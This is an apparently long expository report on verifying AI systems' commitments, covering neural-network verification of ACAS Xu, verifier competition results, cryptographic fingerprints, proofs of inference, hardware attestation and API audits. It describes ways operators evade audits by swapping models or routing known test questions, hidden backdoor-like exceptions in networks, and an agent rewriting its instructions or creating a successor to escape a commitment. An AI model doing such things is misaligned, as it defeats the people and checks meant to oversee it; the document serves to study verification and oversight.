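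Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot, and the strategy is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand. It always bets 1 chip with a winning hand. With a losing hand, it bluffs 40% of the time and otherwise gives up the pot. After a bet, the chance that it is bluffing is 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. An opponent who calls wins 3 chips from a bluff and loses 1 chip to a winning hand, so a call gains (3 × 2 − 1 × 5)/7 = 1/7 of a chip on average, and a fold gains nothing. The opponent's best response is therefore to call, which leaves the strategy with an average of 1.3 chips per hand. If it had bluffed with one in three losing hands, it would have averaged 1.33 whatever the opponent did, so its worst-case loss is about 0.03 chips per hand. Playing against an opponent that always folded would never have revealed this flaw, but calculating the best response does.

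University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) explains why Bowling considers the game "essentially solved". Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. By then, a perfect opponent would be ahead by about 60,000 big blinds on average, but still couldn't be 95% sure that the lead wasn't luck.

The worst-case figure is a guarantee about the program's plan of action, not its full strategy. The table could contain nonsense at points that the program's own earlier moves rule out without changing the figure. Still, a counterparty that cared about one particular response could look it up in the table.

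This method quickly becomes impractical as games get larger. The no-limit version of the game, where players choose how much to bet, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Programs have beaten professionals at it, but nobody could store a strategy for every point, let alone calculate a best response to it.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, began as a table and later became a set of neural networks, so it shows what changes when a policy no longer has entries. Once a second, it takes the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, its own aircraft's speed, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

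Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version thinned out by a factor of about 180 takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of previous advice (five options) and time to loss of separation (nine values). Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights.

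In 2017, a program called Reluplex proved properties of some of these networks. One property is that the network commands a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The proof covers every distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges, including the values between those a tester might try. The full set now has 186 questions, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each. Some of these questions originally took days to answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

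The networks also copy the table poorly where accuracy matters most, when it advises a turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of them with the table entry by entry. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of cases where it advises no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it advises one. Turns take up a small and intricate part of the table, so a network can score well overall while often getting them wrong.

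### The policy in motion

A network that advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead may still cause a collision, because both aircraft keep moving and the advice can change every second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights instead of single outputs. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

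Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as passing within 500 feet at the same altitude. They divided all the ways this could happen into 1,267,200 sets of positions, headings, speeds and previous advice. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the advice would have led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no states remained, the collisions in that set couldn't happen. If the search got back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, they had found a route from ordinary flight to a collision.

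Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so that the number of network runs would be finite. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft still collided when they replayed the flights without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a restricted range of speeds. When the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system has no collisions at the one-second checks. This proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. When they searched speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision at 964, with the aircraft starting at different altitudes. Random simulation would probably have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters of this type, they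 found about seven collisions, none with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

The safety proof applies to the rounded system, and the original networks might behave differently between grid points. But an operator could install the rounding in the aircraft, so that the proof covers the system in use. The same method would suit a pricing system with only a few numerical inputs. If the system rounded each of five inputs to one of 20 levels, there would be 3.2 million possible combinations, and the entrant could run it on all of them.

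### Exact copies and fallback tables

Boniol and colleagues convert the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams instead of networks. A binary decision diagram tests one yes-or-no condition at a time and merges branches that lead to the same answers. Take a pricing rule that fights a firm if it is new and either undercuts the system's price or is large. If the diagram first tests whether the firm is new, a "no" means the rule doesn't fight, and a "yes" leaves at most two more tests. In a poor order, the diagram has to repeat some tests. For one of the tables, a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

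The resulting programs match the tables exactly. Each of the five tables, one for each previous piece of advice, shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. The programs total about 1.5 million lines of code, which is impractical to read, but a computer can answer questions about them quickly. To check a property, it combines the diagrams to find states where the property applies but the policy violates it. If it finds none, the property holds in all of the nearly 90 million states in the table.

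Four of the ten properties from the Reluplex work fail on at least one of the five tables. Boniol and colleagues confirmed the failures in the original tables, although the Reluplex team had proved these properties for some of the networks. So a network can have a property that the policy it imitates lacks. A counterparty therefore cannot assume that a proof about a compressed or retrained copy also holds for the original, or the reverse. It is also unclear whether the properties or the tables correctly describe what the system should do.

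The diagrams store only the final advice, not the score for each option. ACAS Xu needs those scores to deal with several intruders at once, so for now the diagrams can handle only one intruder.

A safety net, as Christensen and colleagues use the term, keeps the network and adds a small table of correct answers for the cases the network gets wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network for everything else. They built safety nets for simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems by running the networks on every state in the full tables, about 39 million. With a good choice of network, at least 97% of the answers were right, and the small table supplied the rest. The combined system therefore gives the correct advice at every grid point.

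This check establishes nothing about inputs between grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the safety net, for which the developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used network verifiers to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed went into the fallback table. This method covers every input in the range, but the developers managed it only with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude.

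Of all these methods, safety nets come closest to proving a complete learned policy correct. But they require a table that already gives the right answer for every case, and an operator that has one needs the network only to save memory. Most developers train a network because they can't write such a table.

### Bounding and splitting

A network verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on each. Suppose a pricing network receives one number, *x*, which ranges from −1, when the entrant's price is far below the system's, to 1, when it is far above. The network has two neurons of a common type, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with 0:

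*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*).

The policy fights if the score *y* = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂ is above 0. The entrant wants to know whether it fights at every price.

The verifier first bounds each neuron. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound doesn't settle the question, because it allows for both neurons outputting 1 at once, which no value of *x* can cause.

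The verifier splits the range at 0. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so *y* is at least 0.5. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *y* is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover every price, so the network always fights.

If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the bound after splitting would be −0.2. The verifier would then try *x* = 1, get a score of exactly −0.2, and report a counterexample in which the network accommodates an entrant with a high price. If a verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, the question stays open.

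The best tools often need fewer splits because they bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Here *h*₁ is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so *y* is at least 0.5 over the whole range and no split is needed.

In larger networks, there can be too many splits to check one by one. Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. But many neurons don't switch within a small range of inputs, and one good bound can remove the need to check a huge number of combinations separately.

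Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, use the same kind of bounding to compare two networks. They join the networks into a larger one that outputs the difference between the two, then bound that difference over a range of inputs. This could be useful when an operator updates a policy. If the old pricing network always scores at least 0.5 and the new one never differs from it by more than 0.2, the new one always scores at least 0.3 and still fights.

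### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions, each about one network, one range of inputs and one property. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Many of the questions are about whether an image classifier gives the right label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of tests.

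| Networks | Weights per network | Questions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifier, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network, but the questions about it concern tiny changes to single pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. The transformers are much smaller but much harder to verify, because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways. The organisers also limit the time for each question, to 100 seconds for the transformers, and the tools would probably solve more questions with more time. The developers of several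 tests had also removed the easiest questions in advance.

Language models are transformers too, but the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their developers simplified them to make verification easier. Kimi-K2, one of the language models that read and wrote strategies in the experiments on program equilibrium, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's transformers. Verifiers have improved quickly, but they are not close to proving how a frontier model behaves over a wide range of prompts.

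An operator can train its network to be easier to verify, but this currently makes the network much less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers was trained so that tools can prove it resists fairly small changes to each pixel. It labels only 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 35% of pictures a verifier can prove that the label stays correct under all such changes. Even with networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 deliberately hard questions.

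### When tools disagree

Nobody knows the right answers to most of the competition's questions beforehand. If two tools give different answers, the one that reports a failure must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A tool that reports success doesn't need to supply evidence, and the organisers accept its answer unless another tool supplies an input that causes a failure.

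Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN could prove it in only 123. The test's developers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so nobody could refute ACT's answers. Those answers may have been right, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests.

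One test uses networks with deliberately hidden failures that standard searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the test's 60 questions and Vibecheck for 39, while some weaker tools found none. This is encouraging for an entrant that suspects a planted exception. An exception hidden by cryptographic means would presumably defeat these searches too, but a verifier that makes no mistakes would then run out of time instead of certifying the network.

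That protection fails if the verifier itself is wrong. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, tools should have to produce a proof whenever they report success. A small, well-tested program could then check each proof, so the entrant wouldn't need to trust the operator's choice of tool.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. If a network calculates its score as 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, it gets 0 instead of 1. A system that fights when the score is above 0 would then accommodate, even though the proof says it fights. Another processor might do the calculation in a different order and get 1.

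Real errors are usually far smaller than this, but they matter when a score is close to the boundary. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to be within the permitted range, with no tolerance, and the organisers ran it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the boundary by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle which are valid, since a different computer might give a different output.

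An operator can allow for rounding by proving a larger margin than the decision needs. In the two-neuron example, the score never falls below 0.5, so an error of 0.0001 couldn't change the decision. The margin has to be larger than any rounding error that could build up in the network, so someone has to bound that error too. A few tools, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, account for rounding themselves. Bak and Tran's method runs the networks instead of reasoning about their formulas, so its results already include rounding, at least on the same hardware and software.

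### How hard the problem is in principle

A computer could in principle answer any of these questions, but the computation can take too long. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an answer, because a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation. For networks with the common type of neuron, however, the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for a large family of other hard problems.

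One of the competition's tests uses formulas from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of short conditions. Its developer turned each formula into a network that can produce an output of at least 1 under the stated constraints exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Four tools solved all 100 of the test's questions, with formulas of up to 100 variables, so NP-completeness doesn't make every case hard.

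Some researchers had drawn stronger conclusions from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds on verification that assumed it are no longer supported. The NP-completeness results still stand because they don't depend on it. The refutation also doesn't make verifiers fast, since an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be too slow to use, and translating a network into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger.

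Worst-case results also have little relevance to an operator that wants others to verify its system, because the operator can choose a network for which the proof is easy.

### One property at a time

Christensen and colleagues observe that formal proofs about collision-avoidance networks have covered only selected properties, and none has shown that a network agrees with the whole table. Almost all network verification is limited in this way. Each question in the competition concerns one property in one range of inputs, so the answer doesn't cover what the network does outside that range.

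This is enough for some commitments. To believe the AI system's threat, an entrant needs only a proof that the system fights on every input that counts as an entry. If the system reads only a few numbers, such as the entrant's price and market share, the entrant can specify those inputs precisely, and current tools could probably handle such a network. But a single price war may last many periods, which gives the entrant the same problem as Bak and Tran. The system might fight in the first week, as proved, but accommodate in the second, after the entrant responds.

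For text, it is hard to state the range of inputs a proof should cover. People might want a chatbot to promise that it will recognise when someone asks whether it is a robot, and that it will recognise risky medical questions. The competition included sentence classifiers for both tasks. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To allow for different wordings, the developers collected paraphrases of a sentence and found the smallest box that contained all their lists. The verifiers then checked whether the small network gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

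It did so in 418 of 1,080 cases. Each of the other 662 contains at least one point that the network gets wrong, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs apply only inside the box, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. They also cover only the small network, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

A pricing system that negotiates in writing would have the same difficulty. Its operator could use a language model to handle the messages and a small network, with proven behavior, to decide whether to fight. The entrant would then know that the small network fights whenever it receives the numbers for an entry. But it would have no proof that the language model would encode the entrant's purchase of an existing shop as an entry.

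## Whether the policy that was checked is the one that acts

Suppose the entrant has read the pricing system's policy, or checked a proof about it, and is satisfied that the system would fight entry. The entrant examined a file, but the system that responds to its entry will run on a machine the operator controls, and may follow a different policy from the one in the file.

### Knowing that a copy is genuine

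Some optimists about conflict between advanced AI systems expect the systems to exchange copies of themselves, which each would inspect to learn what commitments the other had made. When one such argument appeared online, a reader asked how the recipient would know that the copy was genuine. Its writers agreed that the question was important. They knew of no work on programs that read each other that explained how an agent could get evidence that it held the other's real code. They had assumed that advanced systems would find a way, but conceded that such systems might equally find new ways to deceive.

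Another participant suggested letting the recipient read the code and weights directly on the machine that the other system communicates from. But that machine could be running a modified copy that negotiates on behalf of a more powerful original. The recipient would have to keep track of every other copy, including offline ones that start up later. Open access also endangers the system that grants it, since a reader can take the weights. The participant also suggested a trusted third party that signs the model, or hosts it and records its history.

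### What a deployed policy consists of

Even genuine weights don't settle what a system does. In a language-model agent, the weights *W* define a function *f* that turns text into probabilities for the next token. The agent's action is roughly

action = *G*(sample(*f*_W(*c*, *m*, *x*), *T*, *r*)).

Here *c* is the operator's standing instructions, *m* is whatever the system has in memory, and *x* is the new input. The temperature *T* sets how random the choice of tokens is, and *r* is the random numbers used to make that choice. *G* is the surrounding software, which uses tools to turn the text into actions. An operator can change any of these without changing *W*.

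The instructions are the easiest part to change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) added an instruction telling three models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, then asked the models who they were. The models generally said they were LLaMA, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction. Similarly, changing a pricing system's instructions can change its policy without changing its weights. The system might fight if instructed to "answer any new seller with a price war" but accommodate if instructed to "protect this quarter's margin".

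Changes elsewhere can be harder to notice. Suppose a system leaks a customer's data with probability 0.001 when asked a certain question. If a tester sets the temperature to zero, the software always takes the most likely option and the leak never happens. With ordinary sampling, it happens about once in every thousand times the question is asked. An operator who can write to the system's memory can insert a false record that its managers gave up price wars in March. The operator can also edit the tool that posts prices so that it ignores any cut of more than 5%. The transcript would then show the system cutting prices to fight the entrant, but the entrant would face no price war.

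Many such changes are innocent. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest providers of the same model choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them.

### A published fingerprint

An operator can make it possible to detect whether the weights have been swapped by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them in advance. A common method splits the file into blocks and runs each through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes unpredictably if the data change at all. It then hashes the strings in pairs, repeating this with the results until only one string, the fingerprint, is left.

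Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains the two properties it needs, using the example of an insurer whose customers want to know that it still uses the model that passed an audit. The fingerprint must be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find different weights that match it. It must also be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, which is why the operator mixes random numbers into the calculation.

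Someone still has to connect the fingerprint to the right file. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a publisher submits the weights to a trusted registrar, which checks their declared structure and publishes an identifier before anyone sends a request. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) works with open weights, so anyone can recompute the fingerprint. Solberg warns that a client should never take the fingerprint from the server under suspicion. If the weights are secret, the entrant has to rely on whoever inspected the file to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to that file.

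The fingerprint covers every weight, including those that matter only after entry, so the two pricing networks that behaved identically until a new rival appeared would have different fingerprints. An entrant that has learned what a policy contains can therefore use its fingerprint to detect any later change to the weights. This partly verifies the second of the four things, that nobody can change the policy, but the fingerprint can't prevent a change. It also doesn't show what an unexamined file contains or which file is running.

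### Proofs that an output came from the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that the model with a certain fingerprint produced this output from this input. Most systems follow the same steps, though the details differ.

1. The operator replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers. Ordinary results shift slightly with the hardware and with how many requests it handles at once, and a proof needs a single right answer.
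2. The operator runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the intermediate results.
3. The proof system turns each step of the calculation into equations and tests them at random points. For example, to test whether the matrices *A* and *B* multiply to *C*, a checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong *C* almost never passes.
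4. The random points come from a hash of everything the operator has fixed so far, so the operator can't adjust its numbers to suit the test.

Until recently this was far too slow for large models. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. It proves about 110 tokens of that model per second on one processor, or 1,000 in about nine seconds. Solberg's system, Sable, handles smaller models but longer texts. The table also includes zkLLM, a 2024 system, with the time reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

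| System | Weights in the model | Work proved | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion active per token) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |

Checking a FlashProve proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The operator also spends 39 minutes fingerprinting the model, which covers about 16 million requests. Producing proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary use of the model. Solberg's figure is 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. This expense would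 be negligible for a firm that sets one price a day but noticeable for a chatbot company.

A valid proof may leave some of a system's behavior unchecked. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. This setting doesn't cover random sampling, and Solberg points out that if the operator cuts a reply short, it passes as a shorter reply. For example, "We will fight unless the entrant is a charity" could arrive as "We will fight".

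The whole-number version of a model is also a slightly different policy from the ordinary version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of Llama 4 Maverick matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. Even a low rate of disagreement could produce this result. If the two versions disagree on 7% of tokens, a 100-token reply has less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout. Still, an entrant that tested only the ordinary version hasn't tested the version the proofs cover.

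Sable covers more of the deployed policy. Its proof includes every token of the reply, the rule for stopping and the random sampling. The proof needs to cover the sampling if a policy is random. Suppose the pricing system fights with probability 0.6, but the operator would prefer to accommodate after entry. If the operator could run the system five times and publish the answer it preferred, it would have a 92% chance of getting at least one accommodation. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers partly from a number that the client supplies. The operator could still refuse to answer until a client's number gave a result it liked, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

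Sable's client must also see the full input, including the operator's instructions. If the input contains a hidden instruction, the proof is of a different statement, and the client's software rejects it. This is a problem for operators with confidential instructions. Another problem is that each Sable proof reveals a little of the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove facts about hidden instructions, numerical precision and the amount of reasoning without revealing them, and without changing how the provider runs its model. The main result so far took 450 seconds, for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

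Proofs of this kind establish the third thing to verify, that the approved policy is the one acting, but only for outputs that already exist. Before entry, the system has not yet responded, so the entrant knows at most that it could detect a substitution afterwards. That deters the operator only if being caught would harm the operator. A stronger arrangement would have the marketplace accept a price only with a valid proof that the fingerprinted system chose it. The operator could then withhold a price but couldn't post one the system hadn't chosen.

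If a penalty is in place, a weaker but faster proof may be enough. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the operator fingerprints all the intermediate results and reveals only those along a path through the network. The fingerprint takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. A single check could miss some substitutions, but even if it caught only one in ten and never raised a false alarm, a deposit above 10 would make the expected penalty larger than the pricing operator's gain of 1.

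### Evidence from hardware

Attestation replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a chip maker. The processor runs the software in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, and signs a report of what it loaded. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how such reports can cover a model's output. The protected software hashes the weights when it starts, and a verifier compares the result with the published fingerprint. The software then fixes the inputs and signs a statement that ties together the weights, inputs, standing instructions and output. Each signature includes a number that the verifier has just supplied, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

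Attestation slows computation much less than a proof does. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite a slowdown of at most 7% on recent NVIDIA chips. Attestation can also cover the software around the model, which is why the gate for proof-carrying contracts uses it.

Attestation can also cover an agent's memory, and Schlegel and Sun show why this might matter to a counterparty. A seller of secret information has to reveal it before a buyer can judge its value, but the buyer then has no reason to pay. If the buyer's agent runs in attested hardware that deletes the information unless the sale goes through, the seller can safely reveal it. Without such hardware, the buyer could promise to forget the information but keep a hidden copy.

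According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's system, attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." The guide also says the system isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected areas when the attacker has physical access to the machine. If those secrets include the key that signs attestation reports, the attacker can sign a report about software that isn't running.

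*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a complete repair requires new hardware, and that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack because outsiders can't reach them. This is less reassuring for the entrant than for a customer who fears intruders, because the party the entrant distrusts may own the data centre. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that anyone may host their contract gate, since the parties check what runs rather than who runs it. Given these attacks, a host that neither party controls looks safer, an option Ciliberto and colleagues also mention.

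Attestation can also show that the policy that was checked is the one that acts, and unlike a proof of an output, it can do so before entry. But the attestation covers only one machine at one time. The operator could switch that machine off the next day or let another one set the prices. To rule this out, the attested machine would need to hold something no other machine has, such as the only key to the account that posts prices.

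### Audits from outside

A customer who gets neither proofs nor attestation can compare the service's answers with those of the model it names. A substitution is hard to detect this way if the provider has only compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, and the classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than chance. A provider can also make detection harder by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the named model, or by using the substitute for only a fraction of requests.

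*API-TAIL* addresses that last case. The auditor runs the named model on its own computer and measures how surprising each of the service's replies would be coming from that model. An unusual temperature or a repetition penalty makes the whole batch of replies more or less surprising, so the auditor chooses the temperature that best fits the batch and corrects for it. After this correction, some of a substitute's replies are still very surprising, and the auditor raises an alarm if there are too many. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught a substitute, by the share of requests the substitute answered.

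| Named model | Substitute | Replies | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Older version, outside provider | Up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Older version, outside provider | Up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Older version, developer's platform | Up to 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Up to 400 tokens | 94% | 100% | 100% |
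| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller sibling | Up to 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The audit wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time, and the requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents. But the auditor needs the named model's weights, so the audit works only for open models. It also almost never detected the older version of Qwen from its developer's own platform when replies were up to 400 tokens long, though it detected it 42% of the time when replies were up to 30 tokens long and 10% of them were replaced.

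Audits can be more sensitive if they use more than the text's general character. *DiFR* (2025) reports that 300 tokens of output are enough for near-perfect detection of weights stored in only 4 bits each, and that its method also detects sampling errors. With compressed records of the model's internal calculations, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit weights. *TOPLOC* also uses such records, and in its tests it caught every change to the model, instructions or precision without a false alarm.

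These audits give statistical evidence for the third thing to verify, but they cover only the requests that the auditor sent. An operator that runs the approved system until an entry and then switches to another would pass every audit held before the entry. *API-TAIL* also treats different default instructions as legitimate. That makes sense for a customer who wants the right model, but it leaves a serious gap for the entrant, because the instructions may contain the threat.

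Fingerprints, proofs of output, attestations and audits can show that the system setting today's prices is the one with a certain fingerprint. They do not show what the policy does off-path, so they leave open whether the system would fight a new entrant and whether buying an existing shop counts as entry.

### Updates, retirement and successors

A commitment may have to last longer than the system that made it. If the operator promises to fight entry for three years, it will probably want to replace the pricing system during that time. The replacement has a new fingerprint, and what the entrant knew about the old policy's response to entry no longer applies.

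The operator could keep the old system and bring it back only if someone enters. The operator would then need hardware that still runs the old software, and the old system would be responding with little information about the current market. Alternatively, the operator could repeat the original check on each new version. For a small network, it may be enough to prove that the new scores never differ from the old ones by more than the margin of safety, but no existing method can prove this for a large language model across all its inputs.

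An operator could use zero-knowledge proofs of training to show that it trained the new version by an agreed procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights. For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving the covered operations took from 16 seconds for the smallest model to 131 seconds for the largest, not counting the time to fingerprint the weights. Even with such a proof, the entrant would still have to check the new version, because two runs of the same procedure can produce models that respond differently to a situation that neither run included.

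Even a model that stays the same may need a new fingerprint. A FlashProve fingerprint runs out after about 16 million requests, and if the weights are secret, someone has to confirm that the next fingerprint belongs to the same weights file.

An operator can retire a system without ever changing its policy. If the operator shuts down the pricing system in June and nothing takes over its obligations, a competitor can wait until July and enter the market without facing the response the policy prescribed. A third party with the weights and enough money to run them could keep the policy running, but it would also need authority to set the prices.

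A system that writes notes for its own later use changes how it will respond, but this needn't break a commitment. A complete policy depends on everything the system has observed, so it already covers the notes the system would write in each case. It is harder to establish what policy an agent will follow if it can rewrite its instructions or retrain its weights. Its policy could include a rule against such changes, but the counterparty would have to verify that the agent follows the rule in every situation, which is as hard as verifying any other promise. The rule would also have to cover any successor the agent creates, since a pricing agent might leave its own code untouched and write a second program that offers the entrant a truce.

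### What the owner has to commit to

Even if none of this happens, and the pricing system is fixed, attested and proven to fight every entry, its owner can still switch it off.

After an entry, the owner can let the system fight and earn 1, or switch it off and accommodate for 2. The AI system faced the same payoffs before its policy was verified. If switching it off reduces the owner's payoff by *k*, the owner prefers to do so whenever 2 − *k* > 1, or *k* < 1. An entrant that understands this will enter even if it has read the code carefully.

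The policy therefore needs a matching commitment from whoever controls it. The owner could post a deposit of more than 1 and forfeit it if accommodation follows, whether the system chose it, a patch caused it or a person took over. A third party could also hold the only means of changing the system until an agreed date. For a promise, the commitment could be an ordinary contract. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an AI agent is not generally a legal person that can be held liable for a breach, but that the people or companies behind it may be. Contracts work less well for threats, since an entrant is unlikely to sue an operator for failing to start a price war.

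The theory of program equilibrium assumes that players have no further choices once they have submitted their programs. In a tournament the organiser enforces this, but for a deployed system some other party has to, and that party's own commitment then matters. This weakens the claim that readable code is a commitment by itself. A third party that holds the controls could hand them back for a share of the gains, just as Schelling's house buyer could pay to be released from his bet.

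In the entry game, the code adds little if the deposit already makes accommodation unattractive. It is more useful when the terms are complicated, for example when a system cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. A deposit can penalise a departure from those terms, but the code specifies them exactly and applies them without delay.

An owner also has good reason to keep an off switch, because a system may turn out to be faulty or dangerous. A matching commitment can make the owner pay to use the switch without removing it. Suppose the owner forfeits 1.5 by stopping the system during a price war. The owner then won't stop it merely to gain 1 by accommodating the entrant, but will stop it at once and pay the 1.5 on finding that a fault is about to cost 50.
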